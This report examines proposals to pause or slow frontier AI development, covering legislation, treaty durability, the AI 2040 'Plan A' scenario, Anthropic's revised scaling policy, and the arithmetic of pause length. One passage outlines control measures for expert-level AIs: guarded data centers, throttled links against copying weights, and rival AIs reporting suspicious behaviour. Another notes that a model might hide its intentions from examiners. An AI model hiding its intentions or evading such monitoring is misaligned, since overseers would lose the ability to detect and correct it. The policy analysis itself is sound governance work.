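Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause and warned that senators would act if they did not. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed banning the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The ban would limit future growth but would not by itself stop training on existing chips.

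A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a permanent ban. American courts and agencies can enforce a federal law, but the law cannot directly bind developers in China. Congress can also repeal it, so even a law with no end date would depend on continued political support.

The Free Beacon doubts that a treaty would solve the international problem. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognized five nuclear powers when it took effect, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article credits American security guarantees more than the treaty for limiting that number. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. Four new nuclear powers in more than fifty years may count as a partial success. But if a single unsafe superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, an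 AI halt would have to prevent every such failure, and its members would have to stop countries outside the agreement as well as those within it.

Getting a treaty approved may also be difficult. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects President Trump to deal directly with President Xi after an AI incident causes many deaths, but says the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. An agreement between the two presidents could avoid a Senate vote, so it would be easier to make than a treaty, but a later president could also abandon it more easily.

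## The case for a managed slowdown with planned restarts

A long halt requires governments to hold AI at one level for a decade or more while chips improve, methods spread and leaders change. Some researchers want about as much time before superintelligence but doubt that governments could maintain a halt for that long. They would let AI advance slowly under inspection, stop it at agreed levels, and restart when developers could show that the next step was safe. Members would gain something from such an agreement every year, and it might achieve its purpose before it collapsed.

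The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A. The group doesn't predict that governments will take this course, and it puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

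### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), China's leaders have their own worries about AI, and an enforced tie would suit them because they are losing the race. Each country declares its chips, and companies temporarily stop all new training runs. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this first deal as a crude stopgap that governments would later develop into a lasting set of rules.

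Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train and sell the models, but only in data centers that both governments can monitor. The models reach the level of top human experts around 2035 and stay there for five years. In 2026, researchers used formal models to test whether rivals could keep a pause of that length.

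During those five years, billions of AI systems work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. But a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might solve the problem in a few years.

The authors chose expert level because they think people could still control such systems even if they were imperfectly aligned. The AIs would work in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these measures would fail against a superintelligence, so the stop has to come before AI reaches that level.

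Daily life would still change quickly. By the early 2030s the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85 percent a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, while a "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else. This wealth would give governments a reason to stay in the deal, one that a complete halt could not offer. But few governments have ever faced job losses on anything like that scale.

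The restart has no fixed date, and the stop can continue past 2040 if alignment remains unsolved. Deciding when to restart could be difficult because no world regulator would have the final word. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. Kokotajlo describes a case in which the United States is convinced that its next system is safe and starts building superintelligence, but China, Russia and Europe are not convinced. They could destroy the American data centers, but might not dare to if things would probably turn out fine. He considers even this much better than the present race, since everyone would have had years to study the evidence. Still, his example suggests that the most confident country might choose the restart date.

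### What would hold the deal together

The plan is meant to make cheating hard to hide and of little benefit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would trace existing chips, much as the 2025 draft proposes, and move nearly all of them to licensed sites that the other side could inspect.

Plan A expects to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. The monitoring equipment isn't ready, but Astral Codex Ten thinks it could be ready within one or two years, and 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Some chips would still go missing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert around 0.5 percent of the world's compute.

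Plan A differs most from other proposals in requiring total research transparency. Companies would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but model weights and customer conversations would stay private. Rivals could then spot dangerous work early, and each government could see whether the other's regulations were as strict as its own. Companies would also have less commercial reason to push ahead, because competitors could quickly copy whatever they invented.

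Secret projects could copy it too. The author of *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much progress would leak to them under three degrees of openness, and how much of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach governments and the public:

| Rule for research | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all of it | 38% | 90% |
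| Isolated auditors see it and release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

By these guesses, strict secrecy would prevent about four-fifths of the leakage to secret projects, but outsiders could not judge whether it was safe to raise the ceiling. The group prefers the first option and accepts the leakage.

Plan A also lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, partly so that developers can use safer methods that need more compute. This creates an overhang, since anyone who abandoned the deal would have far more hardware than in 2029. To address this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips before its rival could seize them, and both would fall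 back on smaller stockpiles agreed in advance. The data centers might also have kill switches that the rival controlled. Owners would be more likely to defend sites farther from the rival's territory, or to fight a war over them.

### Why the authors prefer this to a shutdown

*AI 2040* also includes a complete shutdown, called Plan S. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is close to Plan S. Kokotajlo objects mainly that a shutdown would not last and that progress would return to full speed when it ended. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a team estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

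That estimate also applies to Plan A, whose deal must last from 2029 to 2040 and so has roughly even odds of surviving until the restart. The authors think a breakdown would do more harm under Plan S because less would have been achieved by then. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments made no progress during an AI halt, its collapse would put them back where they started.

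A shutdown would also make it easier for secret projects to catch up, because the open projects would stop advancing. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the speed of the open projects to keep them ahead. They would still have to be careful, since a secret project would probably steal much of its progress from the open ones. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal's projects, or comes close enough to force the deal's members to act, at about 20 percent.

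The same author guesses that ten years of Plan A, executed well, would give a 95 percent chance of a great future. His guess is 50 percent for a uniform ten-year slowdown with strict limits on compute and no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent for no slowdown. The 95 percent figure assumes that everything holds for ten years, which the team considers about as likely as not. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and gives a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place.

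AI Futures Project does not rule out supporting a shutdown. Replying to a critic under the announcement, it called Plan S "a serious proposal" that might even be better than Plan A. The group would favor Plan S if it thought the deal would be stable and that building stronger AI early would be more dangerous than helpful. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch if a shutdown proved easier to agree on and to keep. He expects it to be harder, but doesn't think anyone knows what will be politically possible after AI has changed the world for a few more years.

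If China refused a deal, the United States could still act alone. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One of his examples is a rule on compute shares like the one his group proposed in August, which would give 80 percent to customers and 20 percent to research and development. These rules would remain in force if the talks failed, and Kokotajlo expects them to slow China too, as his group did in August. But they would gain much less time than Plan A, and China could keep advancing without inspections.

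### A standard for each new level

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar position in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. He thinks governments would struggle to maintain a ban for several decades, because many actors could develop dangerous AI, a new leader could withdraw a country from the agreement, and nobody can reliably verify that rivals have stopped research on algorithms.

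The last problem worries Carlsmith most. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. Governments might prevent this by monitoring researchers everywhere, but he finds the necessary surveillance frightening in itself.

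Plan A gives a more optimistic estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that if China hid 1.5 percent of its own compute, the secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. The two calculations have different end points, and Plan A also predicts that the deal would slow research on algorithms considerably. If it did not, the project could need much less time. One critic of the announcement argued that open publication would speed up this research. Kokotajlo replied that the plan includes serious efforts to restrain the research, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

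Carlsmith would require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, much as some companies' safety policies already do. Restraint would therefore continue after the first restart, and a pause could succeed without lasting until alignment is solved. Governments could also adjust the standard if the agreement failed to stop unapproved projects. If those projects were catching up, waiting for stronger evidence of safety might be more dangerous than moving ahead, so he warns against demanding formal proof of safety before any restart.

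IFP proposes a narrower version for automated AI research. Analysts would set risk thresholds in advance, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as putting existing AI to use.

Someone has to check compliance with a standard, and Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between countries than within one. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. An international body would probably employ people from rival countries, so the United States would expect anything it submitted to reach China. Those secrets could then help covert projects and shorten the time the agreement could safely last. Total research transparency avoids this problem by giving up most of the secrets in advance, but Carlsmith doubts that the leading country's security agencies would accept this.

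He still considers cooperation possible, and uses invented odds to explain why. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If you expect the rival to rush, you have reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and you may well prefer to wait. Each side's restraint depends on whether it expects the other to hold back, so assuming that the other will rush can help bring about a race. The argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

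Carlsmith also thinks limited or temporary success would be worth a lot. He expects a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. Those would be the most valuable years for alignment, since researchers could make the easiest gains first. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, he weighs it against other dangers that safe superintelligence might remove. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Further delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks alignment research could achieve that for years, though maybe not for decades.

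### If the deal fails late

The main objection to Plan A is that it brings the world closer to superintelligence and leaves more hardware available for the last steps toward it. Kokotajlo accepts that if the deal broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when it began. *Five counterintuitive insights* concedes that racing with this much compute could easily be more dangerous than never having slowed down.

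Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, would therefore restrict new compute and allow more progress in software. If his version of the deal failed, companies would still need time to build the extra data centers. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be happy with it. But he still prefers Plan A, because governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break alignment methods than larger versions of familiar ones. And with plenty of compute, developers could use a safe method even if it were ten times less efficient.

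His reply depends on governments actually destroying the chips. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that putting data centers within a rival's reach could tempt the rival to seize them, or lead their owner to destroy them in a false alarm. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they have interests of their own. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who may destroy what, and thinks the talks could quite plausibly fail.

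By 2035 companies in several countries would know how to build expert-level AI, because the deal had required them to publish their methods, and they would still know how even if both sides destroyed every new chip. In the authors' forecast for a world without a deal, superintelligence arrives only about two months after expert-level AI. Falling back to the smaller stockpiles would lengthen this interval, but the parties would still have much less time to repair the deal than if they had stopped in 2029 and stayed there.

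## The case that no pause would hold, or that one might hold too long

The AI Futures Project gives the deal it proposes roughly even odds of lasting a decade. Some critics think that is far too optimistic because each country would gain by cheating. Others worry that governments would keep extending a pause until it became permanent.

### The argument that racing always pays

In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the other player does. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay whose author takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously, argues that racing dominates pausing. It lists four conditions that a pause would need and rejects each of them:

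- The contest must go on indefinitely. Rivals can cooperate for a long time if each values future cooperation more than anything it could gain by cheating now. But the first country to build superintelligence might leave the others no way to catch up, and would then have no retaliation to fear.
- Each side must be able to check that the other is complying. Everyone would notice a nuclear strike within minutes, whereas a dangerous AI project could look like ordinary development or safety research until it succeeded.
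- Pausing must be the rational choice. Nobody knows how likely a rival is to cheat, so the author compares the worst regret that each choice could bring. A country that paused might fall permanently under its rival's control. A country that raced might face sanctions or military strikes, which the author treats as a smaller loss.
- Uncertainty must favor caution. A hiker who fears an avalanche can wait for more information, but a government that waits is staking its sovereignty on a rival's honesty.

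The comparison of regrets leaves out the danger from a country's own superintelligence. If racing could kill everyone, sanctions are not the worst outcome for a country that races. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, adding that the danger should fall as researchers learn more, so a country that defected early would harm itself. The author conceded that winning would then be a gamble, but replied that nobody could tell whether a paused rival was using its chips for alignment or for cheating. The commenter also suggested banning the most advanced chip factories and giant data centers. The author agreed that these would be easier to inspect, but said an unexpected breakthrough might make such facilities unnecessary.

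Critics also doubt that governments can freeze AI, a profitable and general technology, the way they have limited weapons. A nuclear weapon has little everyday use and deters others only if they know about it, whereas AI can write software and help discover drugs, and its owner can profit from it in secret. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between a pause supporter and antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. Antra thinks governments could not regulate training for more than three or four years before somebody defected.

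Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause in the 2023 debate, compares the problem of holding countries to a pause to that of eliminating tax havens. Most governments would like to get rid of tax havens, but they persist because a country that cuts its taxes attracts capital from the rest. A country that defied an AI pause could become far richer than any tax haven. The argument is strongest against a ban on all advanced AI. Most current proposals let people keep using existing models, so a country that defected would gain only the advantage of better models, though that could still be very large.

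### When restraint is the better choice

Whether racing is each side's best choice, whatever the other does, depends on what each expects to happen if both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player always does better by defecting. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each will wait if he expects the other to and go after a rabbit if he doesn't. Katja Grace's 2023 essay for TIME uses a grimmer analogy, in which people are on thin ice and anyone who sprints may drown everybody.

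With Carlsmith's invented odds of extinction (50 percent if your country wins the race, 60 percent if its rival does, 10 percent if both hold back), the choice also depends on how much a government minds losing. Suppose it scores a world that it leads at 100, extinction at 0 and a rival-led world at 50. A world that they share falls halfway between the two, at 75. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The government's average scores are then:

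| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Government rushes | 50 | 35 |

The government does best by matching its rival, so this is a stag hunt. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. But if it scored a rival-led world below about 11, it would do better to rush whatever the rival did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. The example shows that racing need not be the dominant strategy, though a government that hates its rival enough could still reject a pause.

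*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a more general rule. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that superintelligence causes one. A country that races while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD, compared with zero if both pause, so racing is the worse choice once p exceeds W / (W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent, and the post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. One commenter objects that leaders might expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. They would then value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

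In a stag hunt, two countries can cooperate even if they meet only once, so the game does not have to repeat indefinitely. Each still needs good reason to believe the other will hold back, which the post describes as the hard part. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly argues that a pause can serve a country's own interests, because uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. It acknowledges that problems of trust and verification might still prevent a pause, and it cites current investment as a sign that the major powers still expect the gains from racing to outweigh the risks.

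### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's experience suggests that competition can weaken a promise to pause before the promise has any effect. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment after 29 months.

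Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change mainly to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

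In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- The US government had come to favor competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on safety.
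- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, plays down the role of competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he gives his own views, he writes that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws and that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. The original idea allowed developers to continue if others were rushing ahead, and he never meant such policies to bring about a voluntary pause. But he also says Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the old security requirements by then without stopping development, potentially for years, or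 restricting it almost as severely. So the company gave up the pledge when keeping it might soon have required a long halt or similarly severe limits.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments", though it kept some conditional ones. Anthropic says that, while it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model if it cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. It says it will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors meet a high safety standard that it does not. These promises suit a stag hunt, in which each party does best to cooperate if the others do, but the second applies only if Anthropic can find out what its competitors are doing.

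Even after that, the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently do not always punish restraint. Anthropic's reversal is good evidence that outsiders should not rely on a promise that a company can rewrite with its own board's approval. It is much weaker evidence against relying on laws or treaties, which would also bind the company's competitors and so remove its main reason for backing out.

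### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Barnett fears that an AI pause might never end. In 2023 he put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, or repeatedly extend a pause meant to be short. His example is Germany, which suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later made the suspension part of a complete phase-out.

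Barnett argues that a pause could be extended repeatedly. If developers had to prove that a new system was safe before restarting, they would have to rule out that it was hiding its intentions, even from people who examined it closely. He doubts that they could do this within decades without an incredible breakthrough in understanding how models work. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow, so governments would fear a larger sudden jump in capability at the restart and have more reason to extend the pause. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change might also campaign to keep the ban.

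In the conversation with the pause supporter, antra likewise says that politics would make restarting "virtually impossible". Antra also expects somebody to defect within four years, and sees no contradiction between the two predictions. A pause could hold in countries that obey the law while a less careful government or company carried on in secret. The cautious countries would then have no legal way to restart in response, even though the pause was failing to stop the most dangerous work.

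A pause that lasts too long can do harm even if nobody cheats. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which counts only the interests of people alive now. Once developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe, the analysis generally favors delaying by a few years at most, because people who might have benefited from superintelligence would die while they waited. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay.

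Pause advocates have several answers to Barnett. Those who want a pause to last until alignment is solved would not regard an extension as a failure if the problem remained unsolved. Participants in the 2023 debate argued that a moratorium could permit particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, rather than stay fully in force until all advanced AI was proved safe. PauseAI relies on its conditions for resuming, but its demand for "provably safe AI" is the kind of standard that worries Barnett.

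### The powers needed to keep it going

Nora Belrose, another opponent of a pause in that debate, thinks it unlikely that governments could establish a global pause that worked. Even if they could, she would still oppose it, because the institutions needed to enforce it would create too great a risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she considers an existential risk in itself.

Barnett argues that enforcement might become so intrusive because training AI keeps getting cheaper. Computing power has historically halved in price every two to three years, so even a ban that raised the cost of hardware elevenfold might lose its effect within a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost of training further, and researchers can often develop them through small experiments and share them online. He thinks governments would probably need a global police state to hold back both hardware and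 algorithms for more than a few decades, and that the surveillance and distrust might persist after the pause ended.

Some of Barnett's critics replied that states and their citizens would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. In that case, they would avoid tyranny only because the pause had collapsed. Advocates have a better answer, which is that the powers needed to enforce a pause depend on its length. While dangerous training still needs many thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can concentrate on factories and data centers. Once a small cluster was enough, they would have to watch ordinary researchers and computers much more closely. Barnett's warning therefore applies mainly to pauses lasting decades, and he says he is quite uncertain about the merits of a brief one.

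Carlsmith shares some of Belrose's concern, though he favors restraint. He worries that many international schemes would concentrate power, especially if they also tried to supervise continuing safety research and approve new models. He doubts that a body with a worldwide monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI.

### Opposite designs

Someone who expects a pause to break down would design it very differently from someone who expects it to become permanent:

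| Part of the agreement | To prevent early collapse | To prevent a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| End date | None, so that nobody can prepare to race on a known day | A fixed date, with a new vote for any extension |
| Test for restarting | Strict enough to stop a government from approving its own unsafe model | One that developers can realistically pass |
| Inspectors' powers | Broad, covering research as well as chips | Narrow, covering only large concentrations of chips |
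| Withdrawal | Difficult and expensive | Lawful after reasonable notice |

Governments could reduce the conflict by preparing for a halt without starting one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) urges the United States to build the capability to stop dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. Carlsmith similarly wants governments to build "the brakes" so that they can slow AI if stronger evidence shows they need to. Neither idea settles how long a halt should last, but governments could test their inspection methods and agree on rules for restarting before they had to use them.

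Antra expects politicians to discard such plans in a crisis. Antra argues that even if good regulation had a 50 percent chance of passing after an incident, bad regulation would have the same chance and could permanently damage the prospects for alignment. The pause supporter became more wary of pausing, but still thinks that a well-designed plan could work and that politicians would do more damage without one.

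## How announced length turns into expected delay

The risk that a long pause will collapse doesn't alone show that a short one would gain more time, though people who expect a collapse often conclude this. A ten-year pause that breaks down after three years has still lasted three times as long as a one-year pause that everybody obeyed. A fair comparison uses the average time each would stay in force, counting both those that fail early and those that hold.

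Suppose one pause has an announced length of one year and a collapse hazard of 0.05 per year, and another has an announced length of ten years and a hazard of 0.30 per year. Both pauses are hypothetical, the hazards are illustrative, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

### From a hazard to an average

Suppose 1,000 separate agreements each have a hazard of 0.30 a year, or 2.5 percent a month. In the first month 25 collapse, leaving 975. In the second month about 24 collapse, which is 2.5 percent of 975. After a year roughly 740 remain. The loss is 26 percent instead of 30 because the 2.5 percent applies to fewer agreements each month.

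If the steps shrink from months to moments, the share still in force after t years is:

chance of lasting to time t = exp(−ht)

Here h is the yearly hazard, and exp(−ht) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −ht. The chance that the ten-year pause lasts its full term is exp(−3), or 5 percent.

To get the average time in force, add up these chances over the whole announced length. A month that 74 percent of pauses reach adds 0.74 months to the average. For an announced length of L years, the sum is:

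expected time in force = (1 − exp(−hL)) / h

| | One-year pause, h = 0.05 | Ten-year pause, h = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of collapse within the first year | 5% | 26% |
| Chance of reaching full term | 95% | 5% |
| Expected time in force | 0.98 years | 3.17 years |

The ten-year pause will almost certainly end early, and half of all such pauses would collapse within about 2.3 years. On average, it still lasts more than three times as long as the one-year pause. But the average can mislead someone who needs a particular amount of time. If alignment needed exactly one more year, the one-year pause would last long enough 95 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the ten-year pause.

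### Why a longer announcement does not lose time

If announcing a longer pause leaves the hazard unchanged, it cannot lower the expected time in force. Suppose the agreement would break down after eight months. A one-year pause and a ten-year pause would then both last eight months. If it would break down after four years, the one-year pause ends on schedule and the ten-year pause lasts four years. The longer pause lasts at least as long in every case, so it also lasts at least as long on average.

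The formula gives the same answer. Slightly lengthening a pause raises its expected time in force by exp(−hL) for each unit of added length, where exp(−hL) is the chance that the pause is still in force when the extension begins. Because that chance is never negative, lengthening a pause never reduces its expected time in force under the formula.

| Hazard per year | One-year pause | Ten-year pause |
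|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 years | 7.87 years |
| 0.30 | 0.86 years | 3.17 years |

The example therefore already treats the long pause harshly, by giving it six times the hazard of the short one.

The gain from extra length shrinks quickly. At a hazard of 0.30, the first year of a pause adds about ten months to the expected time in force, but the tenth year adds only three weeks. Extending the pause from ten years to twenty adds less than two months. If announcing the longer pause raised the hazard from 0.30 to 0.32, the extension would add nothing.

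*Agreements Have a Clock* finds similar diminishing returns when it measures risk instead of time. In its example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if two countries race. A mutual pause of 12 months lowers that to 27 percent, 24 months to 7 percent, and 48 months to 1.5 percent. These results assume that both countries comply throughout. They also depend heavily on the assumption that, after the restart, the danger ends once either country builds AI better than human scientists in every field. If each country's program instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

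### How a short pause can still win

Anyone who prefers the short pause needs a further claim about what length does. There are several plausible ones:

- Length may raise the hazard, because a government that tolerates one year without better models may not tolerate ten.
- It may make adoption less likely. Nelson, in *From Risk Reduction to Uncertainty Management*, lists limiting an agreement's duration among the current best practices for arms control negotiators.
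- It may increase leakage. Scher and colleagues note that as training becomes more efficient, inspectors must monitor ever smaller groups of chips to verify the same thing, and ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous.
- It may worsen the ending, since a larger overhang can build up.
- It may cost more in delayed benefits. Carlsmith counts this among the costs of restraint, and also worries that badly executed restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

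How large would these effects have to be? Start with no leakage and no catch-up surge, so that expected delay equals expected time in force. Then change one input at a time until the ten-year pause gains no more than the one-year pause:

| Input for the ten-year pause | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of collapse | 0.30 a year | About 1.03 a year |
| Leakage | None | About 69% |
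| Share of the delay that a surge cancels after an unplanned collapse | None | About 83% |

A hazard of 1.03 is very high, since almost two-thirds of such pauses would collapse within a year and the average one would last slightly less than a year. This suggests that a rough rule is to compare the short pause's announced length with 1/h for the long pause, the average time it would last if it had no end date.

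The leakage figure assumes that the one-year pause has no leakage. If a quarter of normal progress continued during that pause too, leakage in the ten-year pause would have to reach about 77 percent to cancel its advantage. By the same ratio, ignoring leakage and surges, the ten-year pause gains more expected delay unless it is less than about 31 percent as likely to be adopted as the one-year pause.

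The surge matters because most of the long pause's expected delay comes from agreements that collapse. The 5 percent that reach full term contribute only 0.50 of the 3.17 years. A surge that cancels 83 percent of the delay after a collapse cuts the other 2.67 years to about 0.46. The calculation applies the same surge to the few one-year pauses that collapse, and the long pause and the one-year pause then each have an expected delay of about 0.96 years.

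Each break-even value looks extreme, but several moderate problems can have the same effect together. If the ten-year pause has a hazard of 0.50 and leakage of 30 percent, and a surge cancels 30 percent of the remaining delay after a collapse, its expected delay falls to 0.99 years. The one-year pause, with its original hazard, no leakage and the same surge, has an expected delay of 0.97 years. Someone could therefore reasonably prefer the short pause without believing that a long one would be hopeless in any single respect.

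Delayed benefits can count against even a pause that works perfectly. Someone who thinks a second year of delay would do more harm than good has reason to reject a ten-year pause, even if it is sure to last.

### When the hazard changes over time

A real hazard is unlikely to stay constant for ten years. The proof above still holds if the hazard rises or falls, provided the announced length doesn't affect it. But how the hazard changes over time greatly affects how long the pause lasts. The table compares three ten-year pauses, each with a 5 percent chance of reaching full term.

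| Yearly hazard | Collapse within the first year | Expected time in force | Chance of reaching year ten, if still in force after year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 0.60 | 3% | 5.0 years | 11% |
| Stays at 0.30 | 26% | 3.2 years | 22% |
| Falls steadily from 0.60 to 0 | 43% | 2.1 years | 47% |

A forecast that a pause has "a 5 percent chance of lasting ten years" is therefore of little use for estimating how much time it would gain. If the hazard, meaning the chance that a surviving pause collapses in a given year, rises over time, the parties get several fairly safe years, but a renewal after that is likely to fail. If the hazard falls, the pause is most likely to collapse early, and one that survives that period is well worth extending.

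Some of the hazard will probably rise. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time a cheating follower needs to catch a paused leader drops from 12 months to 5.74 over two years as compute grows. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years if efficiency tripled every year, the rate they cite.

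Other parts of the hazard could fall, for example as the hardwired pause removed the old training chips.

A leader that pauses alone faces an extreme version of a rising hazard, since it can stop safely only until its rivals catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal study of pacing, finds that, within the class of pauses it considers, no intermediate length is strictly better than both no pause and a pause that uses the whole lead. Even when using the whole lead is the best choice available, the pause can be much too short. In one of the paper's examples, the lead allows a pause of 12 months, but even a leader that paused at once would need 35.5 months of learning to keep later risk under a monthly ceiling.

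### How long real agreements last

Research on treaties gives some idea of real hazards. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tracked 7,966 international agreements that the United States reported between 1982 and 2012. A fifth of them ended during that period, or about 1.2 percent a year, based on 129,518 observations (one per agreement per year).

The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. That average leaves out the four-fifths that were still in force, so it would be a mistake to convert it into a hazard of 1/7.3, or 14 percent a year. Survival analysis avoids this mistake by counting the years that every agreement had lasted so far, including those still in force.

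Nyarko compares treaties, which need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, with executive agreements, which do not. For a typical agreement, the cumulative hazard over the whole period is about 0.15 for a treaty, or roughly a 14 percent chance of breakdown, and 0.5 for an executive agreement, or roughly 40 percent. On this evidence, a deal between the American and Chinese presidents that avoided the Senate would be more likely to break down than a treaty.

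Treaties may last because of the president's commitment rather than the Senate vote itself. Nyarko thinks presidents accept the political difficulty of a treaty when they are strongly committed to what it promises. The gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements was slightly larger when presidents had less support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, though Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, forcing a reluctant president to use a treaty might add little durability.

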